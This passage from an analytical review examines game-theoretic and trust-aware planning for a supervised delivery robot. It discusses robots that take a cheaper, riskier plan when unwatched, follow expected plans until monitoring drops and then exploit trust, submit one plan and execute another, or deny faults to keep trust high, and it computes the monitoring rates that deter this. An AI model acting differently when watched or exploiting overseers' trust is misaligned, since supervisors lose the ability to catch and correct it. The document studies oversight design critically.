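subject to every requirement. Here dₜ is 1 if step t is unexpected and 0 if it is not, and vₜ is the probability that someone sees that step. A designer can add the expected cost of an interruption in the same way, since it also depends on whether anyone is watching.

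The constraint should state the requirement itself, not the plan the person had in mind. Suppose the supervisor confirms that the requirement is a dry parcel. In PDDL, the designer can add a precondition that the robot may put a parcel on a tray only if the tray holds no open drink. Another option for the robot is then to put a lid on the cup for 1 unit and make one trip. This plan has 7 unexpected actions, one more than carrying the parcel and the open cup on a shared tray. With w = 1, the scores are as follows.

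| Plan | Meets the requirement | Score if seen throughout | Score if unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trips | Yes | 14 | 14 |
| One trip, open cup | No | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| One trip, cup with a lid | Yes | 18 | 11 |

The robot makes two trips in the morning and one trip with a lid in the afternoon. If every step is equally likely to be seen, it switches to the single trip with a lid when the probability of being seen falls below 3/7. The parcel stays dry whether or not anyone is watching. Without the constraint, the robot would use the open cup in the afternoon and score 10.

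The constraint has to be in the robot's model. Kulkarni and colleagues put their penalty for carrying drinks with devices in the human's model, where a constraint would affect only what counts as expected. A lower bound on the robot's return does not help either if the robot's model leaves out spills. Without the constraint, the supervisor has to watch often enough to make the safe plan worthwhile for the robot.

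The rule fails when nobody knows which expectations are requirements. If the robot treats them all as requirements, it will always make two trips, but if it treats none of them as requirements, it may ruin the parcel. Asking the supervisor often takes little effort by comparison. If a question takes effort equivalent to 10 units and the answer is that parcels are waterproof, the robot saves at least that much within three deliveries. Until someone answers, the robot should make two trips, because wasted fuel is easier to recover from than a ruined parcel.

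But the supervisor's answer may be wrong. The office may keep drinks and parcels apart because of an accident that everyone has since forgotten, and the supervisor, if asked, would say that it is only a habit. Both query methods described above treat the answer as correct, so the robot would drop the constraint.

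## Setting how often a supervisor should look

Constraints protect the parcel only if someone can add them to the robot's planner. A supervisor whose office rents the delivery robot may have no access to the planner, and can then influence the robot only by looking at what it does and stopping it. Sengupta and colleagues use the game between supervisor and robot mentioned earlier to work out how rarely such a supervisor can look while still giving the robot a reason to make two trips. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2025) is the journal version.

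### The supervision game

The robot chooses between the safe plan of two trips and the plan with the shared tray, which takes less effort. Without knowing which plan the robot has chosen, the supervisor can check the plan and reject it before the robot moves, watch the execution and stop the robot at any point, or do neither. Sengupta and colleagues regard these options, in that order, as showing increasing trust, because a supervisor who does neither has the most to lose if the robot chooses badly.

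Both players want the delivery to succeed, which distinguishes this game from those that security researchers use to schedule patrols against intruders. The players still face different losses, which the table lists for a supervisor who fears a spill.

| Cost | Who bears it | Shared tray | Two trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the plan | Robot | 3.54 | 3.80 |
| Executing the whole plan | Robot | 10 | 14 |
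| Executing it until the supervisor steps in | Robot | 3 | does not arise |
| Failing to achieve the goal | Robot | 20 | 0 |
| Checking the plan | Supervisor | 0.885 | 0.95 |
| Watching the execution | Supervisor | 1.5 | 8 |
| Having to reject the plan | Supervisor | 0.95 | 0 |
| Having to stop the execution | Supervisor | 8 | 0 |
| Being responsible for an unseen violation | Supervisor | 20 | 0 |

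A supervisor who accepts the shared tray never steps in. Their cost of watching that whole plan is 4, and their costs for rejecting, stopping and failing are all zero.

Some of these figures come from running the planner and others are judgements. Fast Downward took 0.177 seconds to find the shared-tray plan and 0.19 seconds to find the safe one. The robot's planning costs are these times multiplied by 20. The supervisor's checking costs are the same times multiplied by 5, on the reasoning that a plan that takes longer to compute also takes longer to review. Watching costs 2 for each passage along the corridor. The penalty for failing is twice the cost of executing the shared-tray plan. Stopping the robot costs the same as watching the safe plan, which the supervisor then has to make the robot carry out. The cost of an unseen violation reflects how many preconditions and effects separate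 the strictest possible supervisor from the most lenient.

### The share of supervisors who accept the cheaper plan

Sengupta and colleagues represent the robot's uncertainty about its supervisor with the robustness r of the lower-cost plan. This is the share of possible human models in which that plan is acceptable. One of the two possible supervisors accepts the shared tray, so r = 1/2. When there are too many models to list, a technique called model counting can calculate the share.

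They then use r as a probability. If the supervisor looks at the shared-tray plan, the robot incurs the penalty of 20 with probability 1 − r and no penalty with probability r. The supervisor's costs of rejecting, stopping and being responsible vary in the same way.

The share of models that accept a plan equals the probability of acceptance only if every model is equally likely. Suppose half of the possible supervisors accept the shared tray, but the one who rejects it for fear of a spill works four days out of five. On a randomly chosen day, the robot has an 80% chance of meeting a supervisor who rejects the tray. A designer who knows the rota should use that figure instead of 50%.

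### Why no pair of fixed choices is stable

Adding up the costs gives each player's payoff when the supervisor objects to the shared tray. Each cell lists the robot's payoff first and the supervisor's second.

| Robot's plan | Supervisor checks the plan | Supervisor watches the execution | Supervisor does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trips | −17.80, −0.95 | −17.80, −8 | −17.80, 0 |
| Shared tray | −23.54, −1.835 | −26.54, −9.5 | −13.54, −20 |

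A pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is a pair of fixed choices from which neither player gains by changing only their own choice. This table has none, because the players' best responses form a cycle. If the supervisor does neither, the robot does better with the shared tray (−13.54 instead of −17.80). If the robot uses the shared tray, the supervisor does best by checking the plan. If the supervisor checks, the robot prefers two trips. If the robot makes two trips, checking wastes effort, so the supervisor prefers to do neither.

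If the supervisor accepts the shared tray, the game does have an equilibrium, in which the robot uses the tray and the supervisor does neither. Zahedi (2023) gives the proof for both types of supervisor in *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*.

The same equilibrium can exist when the players weigh both types together, provided r is high enough. The supervisor has no reason to check if

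(1 − r) · 20 < 0.885 + (1 − r) · 0.95.

With the delivery costs, r would have to exceed about 0.95, which Sengupta and colleagues consider highly unrealistic. A shorter version, *Game-theoretic Model of Trust to Infer Human’s Observation Strategy of Robot Behavior* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021), guarantees the equilibrium only when r = 1. Every supervisor then accepts the cheaper plan, so that plan is also safe and the robot has no dilemma.

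Games without a pure-strategy equilibrium usually have one in which the players choose at random. Sengupta and colleagues reject this solution because the robot would sometimes choose the risky plan, and they want a guarantee that it never does. They do not calculate the equilibrium, but it follows from their payoffs. In it, the supervisor checks 42.6% of plans and the robot uses the shared tray for about 5% of deliveries. More than half of those deliveries would go unchecked, so about 3 deliveries in 100 would put the parcel at risk without anyone knowing.

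Penalising the robot more heavily would not reduce the 5%. At a penalty of 40, the supervisor would need to check only 14% of plans to keep the robot undecided, and in equilibrium would check no more than that. The robot would use the shared tray as often as before, and more of those deliveries would go unseen. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which uses a similar game between an AI system and its auditor, calls this the "paradox of penalties", a term from the older literature on inspection. It also cites laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to the penalty more than the equilibrium predicts, so a heavier penalty may deter somewhat better in practice than in theory.

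### The trust boundary

The alternative is for the supervisor to randomise while the robot does not. Suppose the supervisor checks a share p of plans, watches a share e of executions and does neither for the remaining share n. The robot strictly prefers two trips if

−17.80 > −23.54p − 26.54e − 13.54n.

Since p = 1 − e − n, this simplifies to

10n − 3e − 5.74 < 0.

Sengupta and colleagues call the line where the left-hand side equals zero the trust boundary. On one side of it the safe plan pays for the robot, and on the other it does not. The inequality is easier to interpret when written in terms of the two kinds of monitoring:

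10p + 13e > 4.26.

The robot saves 4.26 by using the shared tray unseen. Compared with going unseen, it loses 10 if the supervisor checks the plan. It loses 13 if the supervisor watches, because by then it has also used 3 units of fuel. Monitoring works when the expected loss is greater than the saving.

If the supervisor only checks plans, they must check more than 4.26/10 = 42.6% of them. If they only watch executions, they must watch more than 4.26/13 = 32.8% of them.

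| Monitoring strategy | Share of deliveries | Supervisor's cost per look | Average cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every plan | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Check as few plans as possible | 42.6% | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Watch every execution | 100% | 8 | 8 |
| Watch as few executions as possible | 32.8% | 8 | 2.62 |

Watching requires the supervisor to look at fewer deliveries than checking does, but its total cost is more than six times as high. Any mixture of the two also has a higher cost than checking alone. This ranking does not depend much on the dubious link between a planner's running time and a person's reviewing time, because watching would become the better choice only if the cost of a check rose from 0.95 to more than 6.1.

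The supervisor can reduce the cost of watching by stopping after the first trip. Once the robot has left the coffee on the desk, the robot can no longer put the parcel next to it, so the supervisor would learn nothing from watching the second. If the two trips take equally long, stopping there halves the cost of each look to 4 and the average cost to 1.31, but checking plans still costs less.

The thresholds are sensitive to the robot's costs. If only the safe plan's cost changed, rising by 2, the saving would rise to 6.26 and the supervisor would have to check 63% of plans. If only the penalty for failing changed, from 20 to 15, they would have to check 85%.

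### Keeping to the rate

At the boundary, the supervisor checks plans exactly as often as in the randomised equilibrium. If the supervisor commits in advance to a slightly higher rate, the robot makes two trips every time, and the supervisor's average cost falls from 0.99 in the equilibrium to 0.40.

It also gives the supervisor a reason to stop checking, because once the robot reliably makes two trips, every check costs 0.95 and finds nothing. A supervisor who decided each morning whether to check would choose not to, and a robot that anticipated this would go back to the shared tray. Sengupta and colleagues' solution therefore requires a supervisor who can commit to a checking rate. Software could enforce the rate by selecting deliveries at random and holding each selected plan until the supervisor approves it.

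Someone who cannot commit to inspecting could instead delegate the job to a separately rewarded supervisor, an idea that *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* draws from economic research. For example, the office could pay the guard for each plan they check. One risk identified in the same research is that the inspector and the inspected may collude.

Committing to a rate of watching matters more when the supervisor can only watch. If the supervisor doesn't commit, the payoffs imply an equilibrium in which the robot uses the shared tray for 43% of deliveries and the supervisor's average loss is 8.65. Committing to watch just under a third of executions reduces that loss to 2.62.

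### When the robot does not know who is supervising

Sengupta and colleagues calculate the boundary only for the type of supervisor who objects, since the other type has no need to monitor. But they also assume that the robot is uncertain which type it has, and the chance of a lenient supervisor makes the robot harder to deter.

The following calculation is not in their paper. Suppose the robot thinks the two types equally likely. If its supervisor checks the plan, the shared tray has an expected payoff of

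0.5 · (−13.54) + 0.5 · (−23.54) = −18.54.

If the supervisor watches the execution, the expected payoff is −20.04. The expected loss from a look is therefore half what it was, and the condition becomes

5p + 6.5e > 4.26.

The supervisor who objects now has to check more than 85% of plans or watch more than 66% of executions. The average cost rises to 0.81 for checking and 5.24 for watching. Checking at the minimum rate saves only about 15% compared with checking every plan.

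In general, both of the original thresholds have to be divided by the probability that the supervisor objects.

| Probability that the supervisor objects | Plans to check | Executions to watch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 33% |
| 80% | 53% | 41% |
| 50% | 85% | 66% |
| 40% | even 100% is too few | 82% |
| 30% | even 100% is too few | even 100% is too few |

In the bottom row, the robot would rather risk being stopped than make two trips, even if it knew that the supervisor would watch everything. Monitoring can therefore catch the robot using the shared tray but can't deter it from trying. This makes the job hardest for a strict supervisor in a mostly lenient office, who would benefit most from telling the robot who is on duty. If the robot can use that information, the thresholds return to those in the top row.

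### How people set their own rate

Sengupta and colleagues tested whether people find a good monitoring rate on their own. Thirty-two engineering graduate students imagined being responsible for a robot for an hour. In each of five trials, they divided the hour between monitoring the robot and grading exam papers. The study treated checking plans and watching executions as a single action. Zahedi gives the payoffs as $1 for each paper graded, up to 200, and a $200 fine if the student monitored too little and the robot did something bad. Students knew the payoffs and knew that the robot might choose a less costly, riskier plan depending on how much they monitored. After each trial, they saw what their choice had earned.

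The optimal monitoring time was 0.327 of the hour, or just under 20 minutes, which corresponds to the threshold for watching. In the first trial, 18 students monitored for longer than this and gave up some of their grading income. Another 9 monitored too little, and the robot's risky plan then failed. Only 5 came close to the optimum.

The students' monitoring times moved towards the optimum over the five trials. In the last two, few students monitored for less than a quarter of the hour or more than three quarters. But Zahedi reports that about 45% had still not come within 0.05 of the optimum after the fourth trial. Twelve students recognised that they faced an optimisation problem, and most of the others experimented.

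Zahedi and colleagues report that the choices in the final trial still differed significantly from the optimum (p = 0.0052). But the test statistic the dissertation gives with this result, 1.71 with 24 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, so it is hard to tell how strong the evidence is.

Students who were unsure of their arithmetic had good reason to monitor for longer than the optimum, because falling just below the threshold risked the $200 fine, while staying just above it lost them a few dollars from grading. Five students did roughly this, staying above the threshold throughout and changing their rate only slightly. Another 15 had high average earnings but varied their rate more, and sometimes lost a lot when they monitored too little.

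The students were willing to take risks, and Sengupta and colleagues suggest that people who gamble on less monitoring may resemble supervisors who would accept the riskier plan. If so, r might be high and the trust boundary would matter less often. They doubt this, because the students were playing a game with no real money or reputation to lose. The comparison also seems weak because someone can gamble on the robot behaving well and still firmly oppose letting it carry parcels next to open coffee.

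Of the 31 students who answered the question, 24 said they would use software that suggested the best rate. One would trust it only if its developer had a strong background in mathematics.

### Telling people the threshold

In a second study, Zahedi and colleagues tested whether such a suggestion works. They had 26 students supervise a simulated delivery over seven rounds. The robot's safe plan took 29 steps and its risky plan took 22. Students watched one step at a time and could stop whenever they liked to label images for points, but could not resume watching in that round. They received $5 plus 60 cents for every 100 points. The researchers told half of them that watching at least 10 steps would keep the robot on the safe plan, and that they could ignore this advice.

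Students who received the advice stayed closer to the threshold. In the final round, their choices were statistically equivalent to it within a margin of 2.5 steps, while the other group's choices still differed significantly from it.

The score drops steeply at the boundary. A student who watched 9 steps earned 137.93 points for labelling but lost 200 as a penalty, ending the round with −62.07. Watching 10 steps would have earned 131.03. Each extra step after that lowered the score by about 7 points, so a cautious student could watch two or three more and lose only about 14 to 21 points.

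These results show that people follow a recommended threshold when a program rewards them for it. In both studies, software played the robot and followed the boundary exactly, so neither tested whether a real robot would respond to monitoring this way.

Both studies also used a continuous block of watching time instead of random looks. In the game, a supervisor with a rate of 33% watches a random third of deliveries. In the second study, students watched the start of every delivery and then left. A robot that knew this schedule could wait until they had gone, and only the rules of the simulation prevented this.

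### Why a robot would want the cheaper plan

The game only makes sense if some plans are worse than others for the robot itself. Sengupta and colleagues accept that robots have no ulterior motives such as laziness, but they rely on an earlier objection to the off-switch game, that a robot may serve more than one party. A robot with other jobs waiting also has reason to save fuel.

The game applies only to a robot whose planner weighs the chance of an interruption against the drawbacks of avoiding it. Changing the monitoring rate would not affect the explicable planners described earlier.

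Such a planner must also treat being stopped as a loss. If the penalty for failing were zero, the robot's best outcome would be to have its plan rejected, because it would spend 3.54 on planning and nothing on fuel. Even if the supervisor checked every plan, two trips would be worthwhile for the robot only if the penalty exceeded 14.26. If the robot is rented, the company that owns it probably sets this penalty, so the supervisor cannot calculate the boundary without the company's help.

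### What the robot knows

The supervisor's checking rate deters the robot only if the robot estimates it accurately. The robot's payoffs depend on the average rate it expects. If it thinks the supervisor is equally likely to check 20% or 70% of plans, it should act as if the rate were 45% and make two trips.

A robot that underestimates how often the supervisor checks its plans can greatly increase the supervisor's cost. Suppose the supervisor checks 45% of plans but the robot believes the figure is 40%. The robot then uses the shared tray, and the supervisor's average cost rises from 0.43 to 11.83, mainly because more than half of these deliveries go unseen. With the delivery costs, a supervisor who sees more than a 5% chance of the robot choosing the shared tray should check every plan. Checking every plan adds only 0.55 to the average cost per delivery compared with checking at the minimum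 rate, so aiming for that boundary is worthwhile only if the robot's response is very reliable. A supervisor who can only watch has much more to gain from looking less often.

The chance of a check must also be above the threshold for each delivery, given what the robot can find out beforehand. A supervisor who checks every plan in the morning and none after noon checks half of them overall, which is above the threshold, but a robot that can tell the time will use the shared tray all afternoon. The supervisor could prevent this by checking a random selection of the afternoon's plans before leaving.

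### When the robot chooses

Checking plans in advance works only because the robot cannot change its plan once it has set off. Sengupta and colleagues explicitly assume that their robot is not malicious and will not show the supervisor one plan and carry out another.

The game's motivating example is a robot that deviates when the human looks away, but the robot in the game has to choose before it knows whether anyone will look. If it could switch later, checking its plan would no longer deter it, because it could submit the two-trip plan and put the parcel on the tray anyway. The supervisor would have to watch the delivery instead, and the minimum average cost would rise from 0.40 to 2.62. If the robot could also detect when someone was watching, it would make two trips when watched and share the tray otherwise. Protecting every delivery would then require watching all of them.

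A log would help with the first problem. If the robot records each object it loads and cannot alter the record, the supervisor can compare what it did with the plan it submitted. This would reveal a switch only afterwards, when a parcel may already be ruined, so it deters the robot only if the owner also penalises it for violations found later. In the game, the supervisor eventually learns of an unseen violation and loses 20, but the robot is not penalised.

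### A single encounter

The game lasts one round, and the supervisor has no history with the robot and no reason to trust it. The robot therefore cannot benefit from a good reputation or face later consequences if the supervisor catches it.

Supervisors tend to monitor a robot less as their trust in it grows over many deliveries. Sengupta and colleagues point out that a robot might choose safe but inefficient plans until its supervisor stopped looking, and then exploit that trust when the stakes were high.

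## Choosing between the expected and the cheaper plan over repeated tasks

Trust-aware planning is designed to produce behaviour similar to what Sengupta and colleagues warned about. The robot follows the plans its supervisor expects while trust is low, then switches to more efficient ones when the supervisor seldom watches. Zahedi and Sreedharan, who developed the method with Verma and Kambhampati, consider this acceptable because they assume the robot's model of the task is correct.

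### Trust levels and monitoring rates

The method plans in two stages. For each task, an ordinary planner finds a few candidate plans. A second planner then chooses among them by solving a Markov decision process over a whole series of tasks, in which the states are levels of the supervisor's trust.

At trust level i, the supervisor monitors the robot with probability ω(i), the monitoring rate, which falls as trust rises. Each level also has its own task, so the supervisor can give the robot different work as trust grows. Planning requires the current trust level, which the robot can find out by asking, as well as what the supervisor expects and when they would stop an unexpected plan. In the supervision game, however, the robot does not know which type of supervisor it has.

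The robot has up to three options for each task. The explicable plan is the lowest-cost plan that exactly matches what the supervisor expects, after an explanation if one is needed. The cheapest plan ignores the supervisor's expectation. A balanced plan lies between the two in cost and distance from the expected plan.

An explicable plan always raises trust by one level, unless trust is already at the top. Any other plan π has three possible results:

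- trust rises one level with probability 1 − ω(i);
- trust stays the same with probability ω(i) · P(π);
- trust falls one level with probability ω(i) · (1 − P(π)).

P(π) lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for plans closer to the expected one. According to the first line, a robot that completes its task unwatched gains trust no matter which plan it used.

The expected cost of a plan at level i is

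(1 − ω(i)) · (cost of completing the plan) + ω(i) · (cost if the supervisor watches).

An explicable plan costs the same whether or not the supervisor is watching. With any other plan, a watching supervisor is expected to step in, so the cost when watched is the cost of the robot's actions up to that point plus a penalty for missing the goal. The planner minimises the total cost over all future tasks, with each task's cost multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step into the future.

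### When the shared tray pays

In the supervision game, two trips cost the robot 17.80, while the shared tray costs 13.54 if nobody watches and 26.54 if the supervisor watches and objects. On a single delivery, the shared tray is therefore the better choice for the robot if

(1 − ω) · 13.54 + ω · 26.54 < 17.80,

which simplifies to ω < 4.26/13, or about 0.328. Sengupta and colleagues arrive at the same number from the supervisor's side, as the lowest rate of watching executions that keeps the robot making two trips.

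The table applies this to four trust levels with monitoring rates that Zahedi and Sreedharan use in a demonstration.

| Trust level | Monitoring rate | Expected cost of two trips | Expected cost of the shared tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1.00 | 17.80 | 26.54 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 17.80 | 23.16 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 17.80 | 19.91 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.24 | 17.80 | 16.66 |

A robot that ignores the future uses the shared tray only at the highest level. A robot that looks ahead also uses it only there if the task is the same at every level. When the supervisor catches it using the tray at level 4, it drops to level 3 and has to make two trips once to return to level 4. The cost is then 17.80, no more than if it had made two trips all along.

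Considering later deliveries changes the robot's choice when the supervisor also watches little at the level below the top. Suppose the rates at levels 3 and 4 were 0.30 and 0.05. At level 3, the shared tray would cost 17.44 on average, 0.36 less than two trips, so a robot that considered only the current delivery would use it. But it would then have a 30% chance of falling to level 2, whereas two trips would take it to level 4 for certain, where less watching lowers the tray's average cost to 14.19. With γ = 0.9, the expected cost of this and all later deliveries is 146.9 if the robot makes two trips and 148.3 if it uses the shared tray.

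### The rover demonstration

Zahedi and Sreedharan first applied the method to a simulated Mars rover supervised by an astronaut. The rover can carry soil, rock and metal samples together, but the astronaut thinks it must empty its store before taking another sample, and must send soil and metal data from a place before taking a picture there. The astronaut therefore expects longer plans than necessary, and the rover's cheapest plans look impossible to the astronaut.

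With the monitoring rates in the table, the planner chose the explicable plan at the first three levels and the cheapest plan at the fourth. Starting from the lowest level, this trust-aware policy had an expected value of −179.34, compared with −415.89 for always following the explicable plan. The values are negative costs, so the policy reduces the expected cost by 57%. The planner computed both values from its own assumptions about trust and monitoring, so the rover would save this much only if people behaved as assumed. No people took part in this comparison.

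In further calculations on an office grid, Zahedi and Sreedharan varied the monitoring rates, the discount factor, the trust values and the order of the tasks. Most settings produced the same policy, which used explicable plans at the two lower trust levels and the cheapest plans at the two higher ones.

### The study with people

In one experiment, 79 people, nearly all students, each supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. The robot had to reach a point on a map or fetch coffee. The participants had a different map from the robot's, so the robot's cheapest route looked impossible or too long to them. Before each round, they chose either to monitor the robot step by step or to label images. They earned 100 points if the robot reached its goal and 100 more for labelling, but lost 200 if it failed. They earned 50 points for stopping the robot.

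After each round, participants rated how predictable and dependable the robot was, how much faith they had in it and how much they trusted it. Their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, determined the trust level, which determined the next task. The robot chose plans differently in each of the four groups, and none of the groups saw balanced plans. In the first group it always followed the explicable plan, and in the second it always followed the cheapest plan. In the third it chose between the two at random, and in the fourth it used the trust-aware policy with a switch after the second level.

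Total cost, which combined the robot's plan costs with about 3 minutes for each monitored round, averaged 155.97 in the trust-aware group and 3170.20 in the always-explicable group. In the final round, trust averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.546 with the random one and 0.385 with the one that always took the lowest-cost route. Trust rose faster with the always-explicable robot than with the trust-aware one. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few participants, this is only weak evidence that the two build trust equally well.

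Zahedi and Sreedharan excluded everyone who monitored the robot in three rounds or fewer, because these people would have seen too little of it to notice how it behaved. The test statistics imply that 52 people remained.

| Robot's policy | Assigned | Analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 18 |
| Always explicable | 18 | 10 |
| Random | 20 | 11 |
| Always cheapest | 17 | 13 |

Trust-aware planning depends on people who rarely monitor the robot, so excluding them removes the case of most interest. They may also have been the best players. If the robot reached its goal whenever it was left alone, as its correct map implies, labelling earned 200 points a round and monitoring at most 100. The robot's behaviour also affects how much people monitor, so excluding people on that basis may have removed different kinds of people from each group. About a quarter of the trust-aware group was excluded,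 compared with almost half of the always-explicable group.

The reported test of the cost difference, t = 9.63, does not fit the printed figures. The standard deviations are 4044.63 for the 10 people in the always-explicable group and 41.18 for the 18 in the trust-aware group, which give a t of about 3.2. The larger deviation is probably a misprint, because no plan cost more than 500. Ten monitored rounds could therefore cost at most about 5,030, and totals averaging 3170 could not have a standard deviation above about 2,500. A standard deviation of 1,348, a third of the printed value, would give exactly 9.63. The difference is significant with either value of t.

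The 95% cost reduction is a poor guide to ordinary tasks because it depends heavily on one task. In three of the four tasks, the explicable plan cost between 1.3 and 2.1 times as much as the cheapest. In the task for the highest trust level, it cost 500 instead of 19, because the expected route led through rubble. A robot that always followed expectations earned trust, reached this task and then incurred that cost repeatedly. If the explicable plan there had cost twice as much as the cheapest, as in the middle two tasks, this robot's total cost would have been around 300, and the trust-aware robot would have halved it instead of reducing it by 95%.

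The trust results are also less firm than they look, because Zahedi and Sreedharan used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The advantage over the random policy in the final round has a p-value of 0.032, which would be about 0.064 in a two-tailed test. The advantage over the always-cheapest robot is much clearer (p = 0.0008).

### Trust gained from deliveries the supervisor would have stopped

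When nobody watches, the rule for trust treats a plan the supervisor would have accepted the same as one they would have stopped. With the rates and costs in the earlier table, the robot would in the long run make about 61% of its deliveries unseen on the shared tray. Half of the rest would be shared trays that the supervisor stopped, and half would be double trips to win back trust. The robot's average cost would fall by about 5%, from 17.80 to 16.88.

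These habits would serve a supervisor badly if they had good reason to fear a spill. Using the supervisor's costs from the supervision game, the habits would cost them 14.9 per delivery on average, compared with 8 for watching every delivery. Most of the 14.9 comes from being responsible for what they did not see. Their trust would still stay near the top, because the rule does not account for a supervisor who discovers the damage later.

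Zahedi and Sreedharan reply that the objection does not arise if the robot's model is right, and that a designer can build in uncertainty if the model may be wrong. The robot would then account for a small chance of failing while unobserved, which would bring a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust. They compare this to the off-switch game, where uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer to a human.

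Suppose the robot gives the shared tray a probability q of ruining the parcel, at a cost of L. On a single delivery, this adds (1 − ω) · q · L to the expected cost of the shared tray. Given the delivery costs, two trips become the better choice at the highest trust level once q · L exceeds 1.5. If L is 20, the robot makes two trips when it estimates the chance of a spill at more than 7.5%. If the supervisor stopped watching altogether, this threshold would rise to 21%, because the robot would no longer risk being stopped. So the less the supervisor watches, the higher the estimated chance of a spill must be before the robot protects the parcel, unless the designer also raises L. Raising L to 200 would lower the 21% threshold to about 2%. Raising L has no effect if the robot's model leaves out spills, because q is then zero.

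Even a robot that weighs its uncertainty correctly can gain trust on false grounds. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) says that research on automation counts trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If parcels keep arriving dry, a supervisor has some warrant for trusting the robot to deliver them dry, but none for believing that it makes two trips. The supervisor may have stopped watching because of that belief.

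Robots that plan with other models of trust have exploited people's trust. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, modelled a person who infers a robot's objective by assuming that it acts rationally. A robot that plans with this model can choose actions for their effect on the person's beliefs. In their user study, the result was fairly benign because the robot communicated more and people became more involved. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) reports simulations in which a robot deliberately lowered a person's trust to exploit their contrary reactions, and proposes rewarding the robot for gaining trust. That would not help in the office, where the robot already gains more trust than its behaviour deserves.

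### Whether trust and monitoring move as the model assumes

Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated how often people monitor at each trust level, using data from every study group except the trust-aware one. From the lowest trust level to the highest, the rates were 0.721, 0.638, 0.523 and 0.233. Monitoring falls as trust rises, mostly between the two highest levels. The delivery robot would again use the shared tray only at the highest trust level.

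People who review the work of AI coding agents behave similarly. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed the agents' code changes, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Approval of human programmers' changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

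Yu and colleagues favour habit over well-founded trust as the explanation for more approvals and fewer comments. However, they did not measure the code's quality, and better code would justify both changes. The distinction matters for the robot's planner because a supervisor who watches less out of habit may keep doing so even after seeing a reason to watch more.

How closely people watch also depends on more than trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 31.8% of the software practitioners surveyed reported paying less attention once an agent had worked reliably several times, but interviewees' oversight also varied with risk, complexity and time pressure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes measurements by the AI company Anthropic in which experienced users automatically approved agents' actions more often but also interrupted the agents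 more often. In terms of the supervision game, these users had moved from checking plans to watching executions, a change that a single monitoring rate for each trust level does not capture.

An online experiment with a simulated hospital robot gives some support to the assumption that unwatched success builds trust. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people choose in each of 60 trials whether to send a robot with medicine or steer it themselves. If they sent it, they did a counting task and then learned whether it had succeeded. A statistical model fitted to 16 people's choices divided trust into low and high. In the model, a person with low trust had a 0.21 probability of moving to high trust after a success. Trust-aware planning assumes that trust rises after every success, though it uses four smaller steps.

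Trust may also fall faster than it recovers. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, drivers' trust dropped immediately when the automation failed and then rebuilt gradually. The planner assumes trust rises or falls one level at a time, so it would underestimate how much trust a robot loses if people react to a rejected plan as they do to a failure. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites earlier findings that operators need about 20 interactions to match their trust to a robot's reliability, twice the number of rounds in Zahedi and Sreedharan's experiment.

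Asking supervisors how much they trust the robot after every delivery would soon annoy them. Zahedi and Sreedharan left the problem of inferring trust to later research. The robot in *When To Seek Help* (2024) estimates a person's trust from their behaviour and uses the estimate to decide when to ask for assistance. It outperformed a version that ignored trust, and people trusted it more. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), the supervisor also had a tracking task. The best policy was to ask for help only when the object was difficult and trust was below a threshold. This threshold was lower when the supervisor was doing well at the tracking task.

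### Keeping trust in line with reliability

Research on trust calibration aims to match people's trust to what a system can do. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, treat trust as a state of the person and trustworthiness as a property of the robot, and argue that designers should maximise trustworthiness. The trust levels in trust-aware planning describe only the person's state, because the model assumes that the robot is reliable.

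The hospital experiment shows why high trust can be a poor target. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average, and steering it every time would have scored higher. People with high trust still sent it on all the simple deliveries and 91% of the complex ones.

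*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) proposes measuring poorly calibrated trust by the reward people lose compared with someone who can tell when the system will be right. By this standard, always sending the hospital robot would lose 32.5 points per delivery and never sending it would lose 15, so more trust would make the score worse.

The effect of the robot's messages on trust after a failure had little to do with their accuracy. High trust stayed high with a probability of 0.88 when the robot denied having made a mistake, 0.83 when it gave a short explanation, 0.74 when it gave a long one and 0.67 when it apologised and made a promise. Only the long explanation and the apology ever restored low trust, and they seldom did. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault, but a planner that only maximised trust would choose denial for every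 supervisor whose trust was still high.

A system could instead monitor the gap between trust and reliability and act when the gap grows. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that does this. It estimates the user's trust, H, mainly from whether they accept its answers, and estimates its own trustworthiness, M, from evidence about its performance. If H − M exceeds a threshold, the user is trusting it too much. With a threshold of 0.1, the same method would warn a supervisor whose trust in a robot is 0.9 if the robot's trustworthiness is 0.7.

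In 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases where someone trusted it too much. The system's rules prescribed explanations in those cases. The estimate of M started from a general benchmark instead of the task at hand, and it depended on an observer judging the evidence at each step. A robot working unobserved has nobody to supply that evidence, so it would need a log or a later inspection.

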